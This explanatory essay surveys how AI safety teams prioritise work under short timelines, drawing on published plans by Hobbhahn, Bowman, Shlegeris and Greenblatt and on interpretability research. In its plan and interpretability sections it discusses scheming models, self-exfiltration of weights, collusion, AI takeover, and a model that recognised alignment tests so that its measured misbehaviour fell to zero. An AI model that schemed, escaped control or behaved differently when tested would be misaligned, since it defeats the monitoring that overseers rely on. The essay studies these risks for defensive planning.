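A team can also spend time now on becoming more capable later. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, says one main reason to delay direct research on a distant danger is that people can't foresee the distant future clearly. Someone who spends ten years on one kind of AI may find that the danger comes from another. But changing course, learning new skills and attracting more people are all more useful if they happen early. Ord thought research on specific risks might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as later, while recruiting people or improving the field's direction could be worth ten times as much.

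Ord was planning for human-level AI in about 25 to 35 years. A team with a year or two can foresee much better which work will matter, because it can study models that probably resemble the dangerous ones. But it also has little time to benefit from growth. If a senior researcher takes a month to build a tool that saves a week of senior time at every model release, it takes five releases to recover that month. At one release every eleven weeks, that is about a year.

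Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives another reason to work on the possibility that AI comes soon, even if it probably won't: fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, so each person's work matters more. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, Cotton-Barratt assumes that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 then raises the chance as much as going from 100 to 200, and one extra researcher-year raises it in proportion to 1/r, where r is the total.

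The value of a little extra work on early AI, compared with the same work on later AI, is therefore

v(soon)/v(later) = p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work is to it, and r is the total work people will have done on it by the time they need a solution. "Soon" meant within 20 years, and "later" meant the following 50. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues for estimates, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product is 3.3, so by these estimates work on early AI was about three times as valuable as work on later AI, even though early AI was much less likely.

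This assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much people do later. In a second model, today's work attracts more work, and the total keeps growing exponentially. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. Multiplying the median estimates, 0.22 for the probabilities and 3 for past work, makes work on early AI worth 0.66 times as much as work on later AI. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models.

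The estimates themselves are even less certain. Only five to eight people gave each one, and multiplying the answers in the first model gives anything from 0.12, using all the lowest, to 153, using all the highest. The formula is still useful for working out what a planner has to believe to favour one case over another. Someone who gives early AI a 20% chance and later AI an 80% chance, and thinks today's work is equally relevant to both, should favour early AI if the later case will receive more than four times as much total work.

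In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor dispute the general conclusion that short timelines offer more leverage. They compare full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. More time allows the field to grow and understand the problem better. They also estimate that, if people avoid an AI takeover, the future is worth 30 to 50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, largely because a slower transition makes it easier to avoid extreme concentration of power. A researcher who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would have to reduce it by about 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good.

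They think experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet that condition. Funders, they think, probably have more influence in the 2035 case because large sums take time to spend well. They call the note rough, and its estimates of how good different futures would be are very hard to check. But the distinction between researchers and funders is sensible. A team whose staff and compute are fixed for six months can't use most of the advantages of a longer wait, so it should lean toward early deadlines even if its funder doesn't.

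Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests planning for roughly the date by which one thinks advanced AI has a 30% chance of arriving. One reason is that a team can change its plan if it turns out to have more time than it prepared for, but may not be able to if it has less. This reasoning doesn't apply to work that has to begin early to succeed.

### Research that more people can't speed up

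Some alignment researchers think serial time, meaning time for steps that must happen one after another, is scarcer than labour. Many people can work in parallel to observe how current models behave, but someone may have to spend years finding the right concepts for a theory of how minds form goals before anyone else can build on them.

Suppose a problem needs 60 researcher-years of separate experiments and three theoretical results, each of which takes a year and depends on the one before. Twenty people can finish the experiments in three years, while two theorists finish the results. Forty people could finish the experiments in 18 months, but the theory would still take three years. If the deadline moves from 40 months away to 30, hiring more people won't get the theory done in time.

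In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains why this limit exists even with unlimited staff. Doubling a factory's inputs can double its output, because the added inputs can make more of the same goods, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing. A larger research staff therefore helps only if someone can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Trammell proposes that effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them at the same time. Better tools can raise this limit, but a team has to plan around the tools it currently has.

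Nobody knows how much AI safety work is serial. Extra theorists can help, because several independent attempts at a theory can raise the chance that one works, but each attempt still needs a minimum amount of time. Ord was least certain about this part of the 2014 argument, and noted that examples from business seemed to involve a couple of years at most.

If more staff time would shorten a project, a planner can list two versions of it and allow at most one to be chosen. For example, the training experiments might take five months and use 4 senior-months, or take three months and use 6. A serial project has only one version, and the main thing the team can change is its start date.

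### Team size and diminishing returns

Most projects need a minimum number of people. Suppose a team has six researchers and three projects, each of which needs at least four people to produce anything. Splitting the researchers evenly would produce nothing, so the team should put at least four on one project and postpone the others.

Once a project has its minimum staff, each extra person usually adds less. Cook and Corlouer (2022) guess in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* that doubling annual spending on research makes it progress 1.23 times as fast. If the same were true of the monitoring project, doubling its 3 senior-months to 6 would raise its value from 10 points to 12.3, a gain of 2.3. The investigation would add 6 points for only 2 senior-months. The team should therefore staff the investigation before adding people to monitoring, even though monitoring is the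 more valuable project.

Cook and Corlouer combine diminishing returns with a threshold in a model of how quickly funders should spend. If P is how well prepared people are when artificial general intelligence arrives, the chance that things go well is

1 / (1 + e^(−k(P − P₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve. Far below P₀, more preparation barely helps. Near P₀ it helps a lot, and well above P₀ most of the benefit has already come. The constant k sets how steep the middle is. The model then searches for the spending schedule with the best chance of success, averaged over possible arrival dates.

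In most cases, the best schedule was to spend 5 to 35% of available capital each year, compared with estimated actual spending of no more than 3%. The best rate was highest when AI was likely to arrive around 2030 and safety was hard. But funders with much less money did better to save until they could afford to spend at the level where extra money makes the most difference. A small safety team can't save researcher-months for later, but it can avoid spreading them across problems where the effort it can give each one will achieve little.

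The percentages deserve little confidence. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". The model also largely ignores research by people outside the funders' control. The authors calculated their starting capital from a pool of wealth, more than half of which belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed less than three weeks after they published.

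### Projects that fail for the same reason

Adding up the values assumes that each project is worth the same whatever else the team does. This is often wrong for safeguards. Suppose two safeguards each miss 20% of attacks. If their misses are independent, only 4% of attacks get past both. If they always miss the same attacks, 20% get past both, and the second safeguard adds no protection.

Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed at the same time.

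The paper checks seven alignment techniques against seven ways they could fail. Training on people's ratings of answers, training on an AI's ratings, and using a weak supervisor to train a stronger model are all easy for labs to adopt, but they share almost all of their weaknesses. All three could fail if the model only pretends to behave well during training, or if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. Training on people's ratings would also fail once a model's answers are too advanced for people to judge. The other two could fail if capabilities jumped suddenly, because the supervisor would be too far behind the model it is training.

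Two other techniques complement each other better. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, which might expose a deceptive model, but the systems could collude. Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and changes them. Collusion doesn't affect this technique, though early deception might. Both techniques could still fail if the model behaves differently in situations unlike its training, a weakness that Dung and Mai find in six of the seven techniques.

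They call the analysis exploratory, and some of the entries are doubtful. For example, iterated amplification, in which a person repeatedly breaks tasks into easier ones for AI systems, is listed in the table as not prone to deception or collusion, but according to the text it may be prone to both. Nobody has tested most of these weaknesses on very capable models. But the advice to favour techniques that fail for different reasons doesn't depend on every entry being right. If a lab's existing safeguard misses 20% of attacks, adding one that independently misses 30% reduces the share that both miss to 6%. If the new safeguard instead misses the same 20% as the existing one, the share stays at 20%, even though that safeguard is better by itself than the one that misses 30%.

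In the five-project example, monitoring and evaluation might both fail if the model can detect when people are watching it. If this makes the pair worth 15 points instead of 18, the original plan falls from 30 points to 27. The team should then replace the evaluation with the investigation, which brings the total to 28. *Robust portfolio modeling with incomplete cost information and project interdependencies* (Liesiö, Mild and Salo, 2008) extends the standard calculation to projects that affect each other's value. A small team could account for these effects by asking, for each pair of projects, what would make both fail.

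### When the values are guesses

Nobody knows whether monitoring is worth 10 points or 3, but sometimes the team doesn't need to know. With 12 senior-months and 100 units, any three of the four short projects fit but all four don't, so the team only has to decide which one is worth least. Deciding about the long project takes more than a ranking, because the team has to know how much more valuable it is than the work it would displace.

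There is some evidence that ranking projects helps even when estimates of their value are poor. Keisler (2004), in *Value of Information in Portfolio Decision Analysis*, simulated organisations choosing among projects of uncertain value. The gain from funding projects in order of estimated value per unit of cost, rather than at random, was often larger than the further gain from refining the estimates. Random choice is a low standard, though, and real safety teams presumably do better already. An organisation whose estimates are all biased toward one kind of work could also rank its projects carefully and still choose badly.

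Ranges let the team allow for more uncertainty. Suppose it thinks monitoring is worth 9 to 11 points, training experiments 9 to 15, evaluation 6 to 10 and investigation 4 to 8. Monitoring and training experiments are each worth at least 9 points and the investigation at most 8, so dropping either to make room for it can't be best. The team only has to choose between the evaluation and the investigation, so more work on the other two estimates would waste time.

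Mild, Liesiö and Salo (2005) developed a general way to do this in *RPM*. A planner finds every set of projects that fits the available people, compute and time and that no other such set beats across the whole range of values, then counts how many of these sets include each project. Two sets qualify here. Both include monitoring and training experiments, and one adds the evaluation while the other adds the investigation. To choose between them, Liesiö, Mild and Salo (2007), in *Preference Programming for Robust Portfolio Modeling and Project Selection*, recommend looking for a set that does reasonably well throughout the range. The set with the evaluation is worth between 24 and 36, and the one with the investigation between 22 and 34, so the evaluation is the safer choice.

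This method also makes it harder to dismiss theoretical work just because nobody can measure its value. A theoretical project that might be worth anywhere from 1 to 30 points would stay on the list if the team had enough people, compute and time for it, and its supporters would have to explain what could make it worth 30.

A small trial project can narrow the range of estimates for a project's value. Suppose the incident is equally likely to be minor, making the investigation worth 2 points, or serious, making it worth 10. The average is still 6, so the original plan is still best. But that plan leaves one senior-month spare, which the team could use to read the logs before the evaluation begins. If the incident is serious, the team replaces the evaluation with the investigation and gets 32 points. If it is minor, the team continues with the original plan and gets 30. Reading the logs therefore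 raises the average total from 30 to 31.

If the two possibilities were 5 and 7, the trial would be worth nothing, because the team would choose the evaluation either way. Before starting a trial, the team should write down which result would change its plan. *Components of Portfolio Value of Information* (Zan and Bickel, 2013) distinguishes information that changes the order of projects from information that shows a project isn't worth doing. The second kind can matter even when the team has resources to spare, because it may show that a planned method makes a model better at hiding its mistakes.

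Teams can run several trials at once. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, modelled research in which a few attempts are far more valuable than the rest, and found that the cheaper each trial is, the more of them an organisation should run. Adding a second round of trials was more profitable than running them all at once, but further rounds made little difference. A safety team might therefore give five ideas two weeks each, then spend another month on the best two. This suits filters and tests better than theory, since two weeks is rarely enough to show whether a new theory is any good.

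## What do plans for short timelines put first?

People who publish plans for very advanced AI arriving within two or three years generally state roughly how much time, staff and goodwill they expect, then sort the work by judgement. Hardly any of them have estimated the value of every project, and the senior staff time and compute it needs, and used software to choose among the projects. They expect very different amounts of time, staff and goodwill, so comparing their plans shows which work they would give up last.

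### A minimum for 2027

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research imagines that a frontier lab asks for a safety plan. The lab firmly expects to build AGI by 2027 and will carry out any plan that delays it by no more than three months. Hobbhahn gives a first answer and asks others for better ones.

The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. Nobody makes a breakthrough in interpretability or in supervising AI smarter than its supervisors, so labs have to use improved versions of the tools they had in early 2025. Governments pass no major laws and sign no major treaties, and no lab stops racing. Hobbhahn's median forecast was that AI would replace a top lab researcher in 2027, but any chance of that above 10% would be reason enough to have a plan.

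One of the plan's two minimum goals is to protect the model's weights to at least Level 4 of the five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, by the time an AI can replace a top researcher. Level 4 protects against routine attacks by governments, and Level 5 against the attacks those governments prioritize most. If someone steals the weights, or the model copies itself to an outside computer, the lab's other safeguards no longer apply to that copy.

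The other goal is to ensure that the first AI to make research much faster, perhaps ten times as fast, is not successfully *scheming*, which means hiding its own aims from the lab while acting on them. If the lab can trust this AI, it can use the AI for safety research on the next one. Hobbhahn hopes to get a century's worth of human safety research done in less than a year. At ten times the human pace, that would take ten years, so the plan needs a much larger speed-up soon afterwards.

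Hobbhahn then divides the work into layers. The first begins with keeping models' written reasoning readable and honest. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can check it for signs of bad intentions. Hobbhahn would accept double the running cost to keep the reasoning readable and honest, and up to five times the cost where the stakes are high.

As long as the model's reasoning is readable, the main defence is monitoring what the model writes and does. If the reasoning stops being readable, the main defence is AI control, which has to work even when the model acts against its operators. In either case, the lab keeps the other method as a backup. The first layer also includes security, research on how scheming develops, and evaluations. Hobbhahn guesses that testing a monitoring or control method takes at least as much work as inventing it, so a team that plans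 to spend three months inventing a monitor should probably allow six months to invent and test it.

The second layer contains better alignment training, interpretability, supervision of strong models, openness about the lab's safety reasoning, and a culture that puts safety first. Hobbhahn thinks they all matter but considers it too risky to count on solving the fundamentals first. The post doesn't describe the further layers. Hobbhahn compares the result to a car with brakes but no seat belts or airbags.

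Plans have to scale back some items even within a layer. Hobbhahn doubts that a lab could reach full Level 5 security in two or three years. A more achievable step is to give the lab's security staff each new model about three months before release so they can use it to find weaknesses. A whole company can't acquire a military-style safety culture in that time, but its leaders can at least agree on what evidence would make them pause.

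This order largely agrees with the lead times estimated earlier, which are much shorter for monitors than for interpretability tools. But the plan doesn't include a budget. Hobbhahn recognises this and suggests that someone assume a safety budget and a level of risk, then work out which actions fit and how much they would help. Until someone does, a lab can use the plan to decide that monitoring comes before interpretability, but not how many people should work on monitoring.

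### A longer list from inside a lab

Hobbhahn thought the existing plans were insufficient for the stakes. One of them was a checklist that Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, had published in 2024. Bowman divided the future into three periods: before AI can replace people in every job they can do remotely, from then until it is broadly superhuman, and after that. The checklist has nearly twenty goals for the first period alone, including alignment, security, forecasting, society's defences, preparing to pause, and the welfare of AI systems.

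That is close to a coverage plan, but Bowman does say how to choose among technical projects. A *safety case* is an argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in particular circumstances. Bowman wants the lab to keep a few draft safety cases for situations it may face, and to rank projects by how likely they are to contribute to one. For example, if a draft depends on a monitor catching 95% of sabotage attempts and nobody has measured the monitor's detection rate, measuring it ranks near the top. This rule undervalues research that nobody has yet thought to include in a draft.

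Bowman also says that staying close to the frontier is perhaps Anthropic's top priority in the first period, subject to demanding safety constraints. A lab that falls behind can't study the most capable models or set an example for its competitors. But this priority puts capability research first in a safety plan, and Hobbhahn's minimum doesn't require that.

Bowman's checklist allows for imperfect alignment at first, because the lab will watch its models closely. But before AI becomes broadly superhuman, the lab has to solve alignment "fully, perfectly", or a nearly equivalent problem, with AI systems doing much of the work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI control, objected that Bowman had listed no concrete research projects that might achieve this. Greenblatt would rather governments stopped anyone from building much smarter AI for some years. He also gave interpretability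 less than a 10% chance of cutting risk tenfold compared with simpler methods.

Their disagreement about security is more urgent. Greenblatt wanted Level 5 security once AI made capability researchers more than five times as productive, whereas Bowman seemed to expect something like Level 4 at that point. Cotra's rough guess is that the speed-up is already about tenfold. If that is right, labs should already have Level 5 security by Greenblatt's standard, but Hobbhahn doubted they could reach that level in time.

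A 2025 essay on Anthropic's alignment blog describes an approach that relies less on getting alignment right the first time. The lab audits a model with many methods while training it. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, researchers look for the rough cause, go back to an earlier point in training and try again. If they keep failing in the same way, they change the plan. If each attempt takes two weeks, a lab that accepts a three-month delay has about six attempts. It can only use them well if its audits still work on models that recognise when they are being tested.

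### Ten people on the inside

Bowman and Hobbhahn both assume that the lab's leaders want a safety plan. Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, considers what to do if they don't. Buck Shlegeris, who also works at Redwood, describes four situations:

- The developer insists on strong evidence of safety. It wants less than a 1% chance that its AI escapes in the first year, and less than 5% even if the AI tries pretty hard.
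- The developer is reasonable but in a huge rush, so it can't take as much care as it would like.
- The developer is in a rush, bad at implementing safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them.
- The developer is fighting a war and would find defeat as bad as an AI takeover, so it accepts much larger risks.

Most of the post is about one version of the third situation, in which ten employees are seriously worried about misalignment and the company tolerates them as long as that is easier than firing them. They can gather evidence of danger, add safeguards and do alignment research, but their safeguards have to use few resources and make almost no work for anyone else. For example, they could probably review what the company's AI agents did the day before, but they couldn't make every engineer get permission before starting an agent.

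Shlegeris imagines the group having 3% of the company's compute, which readers thought was too much. Rohin Shah, of Google DeepMind, started from 1% because the group would make up that share of perhaps 1,000 researchers. He then lowered the figure to 0.3% because the group wouldn't be doing compute-heavy capability work and the company would value its work less.

Three per cent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would be about 52,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, two and a half times the total OpenAI promised in 2023. The sceptics are probably right that a careless company wouldn't give ten people that much, but even 0.3% would be about 5,200 H100-equivalents. At the earlier price of $16,000 each per year, those would cost $84 million a year, or over $8 million for each member of the group. For most experiments, the group would run out of people and goodwill before it ran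 out of chips. Monitoring could be an exception, because the compute it needs grows with the amount of work the company's AI agents do.

Shah's bigger objection was that almost every useful safeguard affects other people's work. Even finding out what another team is doing takes up that team's time. He made a partial exception for reviewing AI agents' work afterwards. Other readers worried that the company would stop hiring people with these concerns, or move its most advanced work to a small, secret group. A good plan for the ten therefore has to include keeping their jobs and staying on good terms with their colleagues.

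People elsewhere can help by developing methods that such a group could adopt. If one careless company is clearly ahead, Shlegeris suggests that more responsible labs might do more good by developing safeguards for it than by making their own weaker models safer. If several companies are equally far ahead, the ten should concentrate on preventing disasters at their own company and leave to the others the research that benefits everyone.

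It also matters who stays, because some companies have fewer than ten safety staff. Shlegeris usually advises people not to leave a company that has very few safety staff, but makes an exception for Anthropic, which has many. On this view, a departure like Benton's does much less harm than the same departure from xAI, where Olson counted two or three people working full-time on safety.

### How to spend a lead

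In October 2025, Greenblatt set out four plans that depend on political will and on how much time a developer can afford to spend on safety:

- In Plan A, countries agree to slow AI development and put much more effort into safety.
- In Plan B, the US government helps American companies gain time over their foreign rivals.
- In Plan C, governments do little, but the leading company is willing to spend its lead on safety.
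- In Plan D, the leading company isn't willing to do this, and a small group of employees does what it can.

A *lead* is the time until a competitor catches up. A company with a six-month lead can pause for nearly six months and still be first. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises rough notes by Greenblatt and a co-author on how to use the lead in Plan C, where it is one to twelve months.

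Plans for short timelines would usually have a company use most of its lead over competitors late. The company keeps developing its AI until it is capable enough to take over safety research, then pauses and spends most of the lead making that AI trustworthy. It then hands the AI the work of developing and aligning later systems. The company should save some of the lead, because the AI will also need time to deal with competitors.

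A company that pauses to do safety research gets more done if it pauses later, when AI can do more of the work. Suppose it has a six-month lead over its competitors. If it pauses when AI makes safety research three times as fast, it gets the equivalent of 18 months' progress. If it waits until the speed-up is tenfold, it gets 60 months' progress. But while it waits, it has to use increasingly dangerous models that it doesn't yet trust, so it should pause earlier if its control methods are about to fail. An early slowdown may also use up little of the lead if competitors make progress mainly by stealing the company's work, because they will slow down too.

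In their notes, Greenblatt and the co-author call a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome" of Plan C. In his reply to Bowman, Greenblatt had put the risk from AI not much smarter than people at around 25%, even if developers made only a token effort, by combining a 30% chance of severe misalignment with some chance of getting lucky. Plan C continues to much more capable AI, so the lower number doesn't mean that a token effort is safer. Both estimates are personal judgements, and another expert could reasonably give very different ones.

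### What goes first when resources shrink

The table runs roughly from the most resources to the least. The plans don't all use these categories, so some entries are interpretations.

| Plan | Resources | Keeps | Postpones | Drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's Plan A | international agreement, years of extra time | most kinds of safety research | much smarter AI | the race between countries |
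| Greenblatt's Plan B | US government support | control, security and alignment, with more time for each | handing work over to AI | reliance on one company's lead |
| Bowman's checklist | a willing lab near the frontier | nearly every kind of safety work | aligning superhuman AI | very little |
| Hobbhahn's minimum | two to three years, a delay of up to three months | readable reasoning, monitoring, control, scheming research, evaluations, security | interpretability, better training, culture | full protection against the strongest attackers |
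| Greenblatt's Plan C | a lead of 1 to 12 months | control, then alignment of an AI that can do safety research | aligning its successors | high confidence that the plan is safe |
| Shlegeris's ten people, similar to Plan D | ten staff, perhaps 0.3 to 3% of compute, little goodwill | cheap safeguards, evidence of danger, some alignment research | research that people elsewhere can do | anything that slows colleagues down |

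Every plan for a lab includes some way to limit the harm from models that nobody yet trusts, along with tests of whether it works. Plans that assume the company's leaders cooperate also put security of the model weights near the top of the list, though ten employees can't introduce it on their own. The lab plans also rely on AI systems to do much of the work of aligning far more capable AI, so they will all have the same problem if those systems turn out to be poor or untrustworthy researchers.

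Interpretability drops the most in priority in plans for short timelines. Bowman's checklist included it among Anthropic's distinguishing bets, but Hobbhahn puts it in his second layer, and it has no particular role in the work Shlegeris outlines for ten people. A planner shouldn't treat these as independent judgements, because Greenblatt and Shlegeris, who work together, commented on Hobbhahn's draft.

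### Are the assumptions holding up?

Hobbhahn expected models in 2026 to complete eight-hour machine-learning tasks reliably. METR's time horizon of up to 27 hours is much longer, but it refers to tasks that a model completes only half the time. The faster possibility, in which AI replaced a top researcher by the end of 2025, didn't happen.

The roadmap defines the preparation period as ending when AI speeds up the labour in AI research threefold. If Cotra's guess of tenfold is right, that period is already over at Anthropic. This is uncertain because METR gives a wide range for the lab's overall acceleration, but a team that plans to begin serious work on control "once AI is useful for research" should probably start now.

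The hope that AI reasoning will be readable and honest is more doubtful. Under Hobbhahn's plan, UK AISI's warning about monitoring is a reason to put more work into control. Toby Ord told Wiblin (2026) that research that trades readable AI reasoning for a large gain in capability could be among the most harmful ever conducted. Hobbhahn wanted labs to give such research low priority.

The pessimism about interpretability still looks reasonable, given the scaling problems described in the November 2026 survey. Anthropic has so far postponed its next big training run by no more than Hobbhahn's three months. Anthropic and xAI differ so much in safety staffing that one plan for "a typical lab" would suit neither.

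### What the plans leave out

One reader pointed out that Hobbhahn's plan assumes governments won't react in time, and so leaves out work that could make them react sooner or better. That work includes explaining the risks to senior officials, preparing for emergencies and deciding what the other labs should do if one gets far ahead. The reader accepted the assumption as plausible but thought the US government's behaviour was hard to predict. Its priorities changed very quickly after the attacks of September 2001, for example.

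Hobbhahn welcomed the idea of a companion plan for governments. The AI Futures Project has since written one, also called Plan A, in which the United States and China reach an agreement over chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes it as a wish list rather than a prediction. A safety team can't negotiate such an agreement, but it can produce clear demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. Hobbhahn and Bowman both include these in their plans, and Shlegeris's ten people would gather evidence too. When a team has a striking result, spending a few extra days explaining it to officials may be among the best uses of its time.

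Nobody has shown that the minimum is enough. In an interview with Reed (2026), the head of Resolution, a new safety non-profit, said that the leading companies all had broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence, and that these might work but nobody had a strong argument that they would. Hobbhahn calls his plan a best guess with almost no theoretical grounding.

Some parts of the minimum may not be necessary. Hobbhahn wrote that a plan without the first layer would very likely end in catastrophe. A reader asked whether this was true of a lab that monitored readable reasoning well but had no second line of defence. Hobbhahn replied that he meant the risk would be higher than people should accept, not that catastrophe was nearly certain.

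The difference matters to a team that can't complete the whole layer. If every item were strictly necessary, doing five of the six would achieve almost nothing, and the team should demand more resources or oppose the project. If each item reduces the risk somewhat, the team should start with whichever reduces it most per month of senior staff time. Hobbhahn's reply supports the second approach.

### Betting on an early date

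A plan that assumes powerful AI will arrive in 2027 may waste effort if it arrives in 2040. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worries about this in *Import AI 405*. Clark had so far recommended "no regret" actions that help whenever powerful AI arrives, such as building up outside evaluators, monitoring AI's effects on the economy and improving labs' security. But he thought these would almost certainly not be enough if it arrived in late 2026 or 2027.

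Stronger measures could be a mistake if timelines are long. Extreme security would make labs unpleasant to work in, and they might abandon it after a few years. Compulsory testing before release would slow development and could provoke a backlash. If experts warn loudly about a particular misuse that then doesn't happen, people may ignore the next warning. Level 5 security clearly carries this risk of being a mistake. Monitoring carries less of it, because even if a monitor is soon out of date, the team still knows how to build the next.

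Some people would avoid the problem by choosing work that is useful on any timeline. *Enough about AI timelines* recommends campaigning for a pause, which doesn't depend on exactly how capable models have become. One reply agreed that people plan too much around a single median year, but suggested planning around the whole range of possible dates. A plan can then include some work that is very valuable in only part of that range.

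Ord's Forethought essay also recommends this. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it is between 3 and 100 years away. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, known for short timelines, gives only a 28% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current US presidential term. He gives 35% to the next term, 13% to the one after that and 24% to later dates. If AI this capable takes until 2035, other companies may be in the lead and models may work differently, and much of the research on today's systems could then lose its value.

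Ord wants governments and academics to prepare more for early AI, but suspects that people already working on AI risk may have gone from hedging against it to betting on it. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should choose it about half the time. The two-year project in the worked example needed a 70% chance of having enough time, but a person's best option can be worth choosing with a lower chance because it is often several times better than the next one.

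A reader of the Forethought essay replied that most people should still focus on short timelines. Cotton-Barratt had argued that early AI is more neglected. The reader added that it is easier to plan for, because the world will still resemble today's, and that the risk is probably higher if AI comes soon, so there is more of it to reduce. Another reader doubted that this focus does little harm if timelines are long, because Anthropic and others use the possibility of early AI to justify pushing the frontier forward. This objection is a serious problem for Bowman's top priority, but not for a team building monitors.

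MacAskill and Taylor's estimate that avoiding a takeover is worth more in 2035 than in 2027 is relevant here too. The appendix to *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, the forum version of their note, shows where it comes from. Each of them multiplied the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and then making good collective decisions. For 2027, Taylor's figures give

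0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 ≈ 0.21

and for 2035 they give about 0.27, which is 29% more. MacAskill's results are only 0.044 and 0.068, but the increase is 54%. They disagree fivefold about how good the future is likely to be, yet agree roughly on the comparison that matters for choosing a date. Two people who work together are weak evidence, however, and they call several of the inputs "illegible guesses".

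Whether the next person should work on early or later AI also depends on how many people already work on each. Suppose, as Cotton-Barratt did, that one more person's contribution is inversely proportional to the number already working on the same problem. Suppose also that 100 people work on AI risk, that early AI has a probability of 28%, and that work on it matters three times as much as work on later AI. Early AI then has a weight of 0.84 (0.28 × 3) and later AI a weight of 0.72, so the best split is 54 people on early AI and 46 on later AI.

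If 80 people already work on early AI, one more adds 0.84/80, or about 0.011. If only 20 work on later AI, one more there adds 0.72/20, or 0.036, more than three times as much. This is Ord's case. But if another 100 people will join the work on later AI before anyone needs the results, the extra person adds only 0.72/120, or 0.006, and should work on early AI instead. The field has been growing fast enough that 100 more people joining is quite possible.

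Growth can't replace work that has to start early, such as founding a field or training senior researchers. Ord therefore told Wiblin that people should specialise according to their skills and opportunities, with some preparing for AI that arrives next year and others for AI that arrives after 2040. This works only if someone knows how the effort is divided, and Ord admits that it is hard to know about all the work under way. A large funder could find out fairly easily by asking every grantee when their work would start to be useful.

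## What have the labs' safety teams cut or postponed?

Changes of direction inside the labs are better evidence than published plans of how researchers choose when they can't do everything. Publishing a plan takes little effort, while a team that stops work it has spent years on gives up a great deal. Most teams drop projects without explaining why, but the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both said publicly why they moved away from their original aim.

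### Reading a model like source code

Programmers write readable source code, which a computer converts into instructions that people can hardly follow. With patience, a programmer can work backwards from the instructions to something like the original code. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues, quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), proposed doing the same with language models. They hoped this would explain existing safety problems and perhaps predict those of models not yet built. In the most ambitious version, researchers would understand a model so completely that they could be certain it wasn't deceiving anyone.

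A model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations, many of which are the outputs of small calculating units called neurons. Early researchers found that many neurons respond to more than one concept, which makes a model much harder to reverse-engineer. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a model has more concepts than neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron is part of many patterns.

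A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to separate these patterns. Suppose an activation is a list x of 4,000 numbers. The autoencoder turns it into a much longer list f of perhaps 100,000 numbers, almost all of them zero, and then uses f to rebuild the original list as x̂. In a simple version, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

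The first part measures how far the rebuilt list is from the original. The second part penalises the autoencoder for using many entries of f at once (none of them can be negative), and λ sets the balance between the two parts. If this works, each entry of f, called a *feature*, stands for something a person can recognise, such as French text or the name of a city. Researchers can then study how the features affect one another and the model's output.

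### Google DeepMind stops pursuing full understanding

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It found designs that rebuilt activations more accurately with the same number of features, but nobody knew how useful that improvement was, such as whether reducing the error by a quarter would let a researcher catch a lie they would otherwise have missed. Nanda, who leads the team, admits in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to having learned little in the first half of that year.

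The team learned more by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from their features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders also did poorly at making a model forget specific knowledge. Simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. Sparse autoencoders were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that show whether a model knows any facts about a person. The team reduced its work on them because this ability didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's effort.

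*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a wider change. The team no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole models. It starts from a goal that would help with future AI, then looks for a *proxy task*, a related problem on today's models where researchers can measure their success.

Their main example is work by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers took its activations on a prompt about being in a test and subtracted its activations on a prompt about talking to a real user. The difference is a *steering vector*, v. They then changed the model's activations during the alignment tests from a to

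a − kv

where k sets the strength of the change. With its awareness of being tested partly suppressed, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. This took a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The 8% needs some caution, since changing a model's activations can have side effects, and Google DeepMind considers ruling these out a core difficulty of such work. But Anthropic had learned that the 0% was wrong before it released the model.

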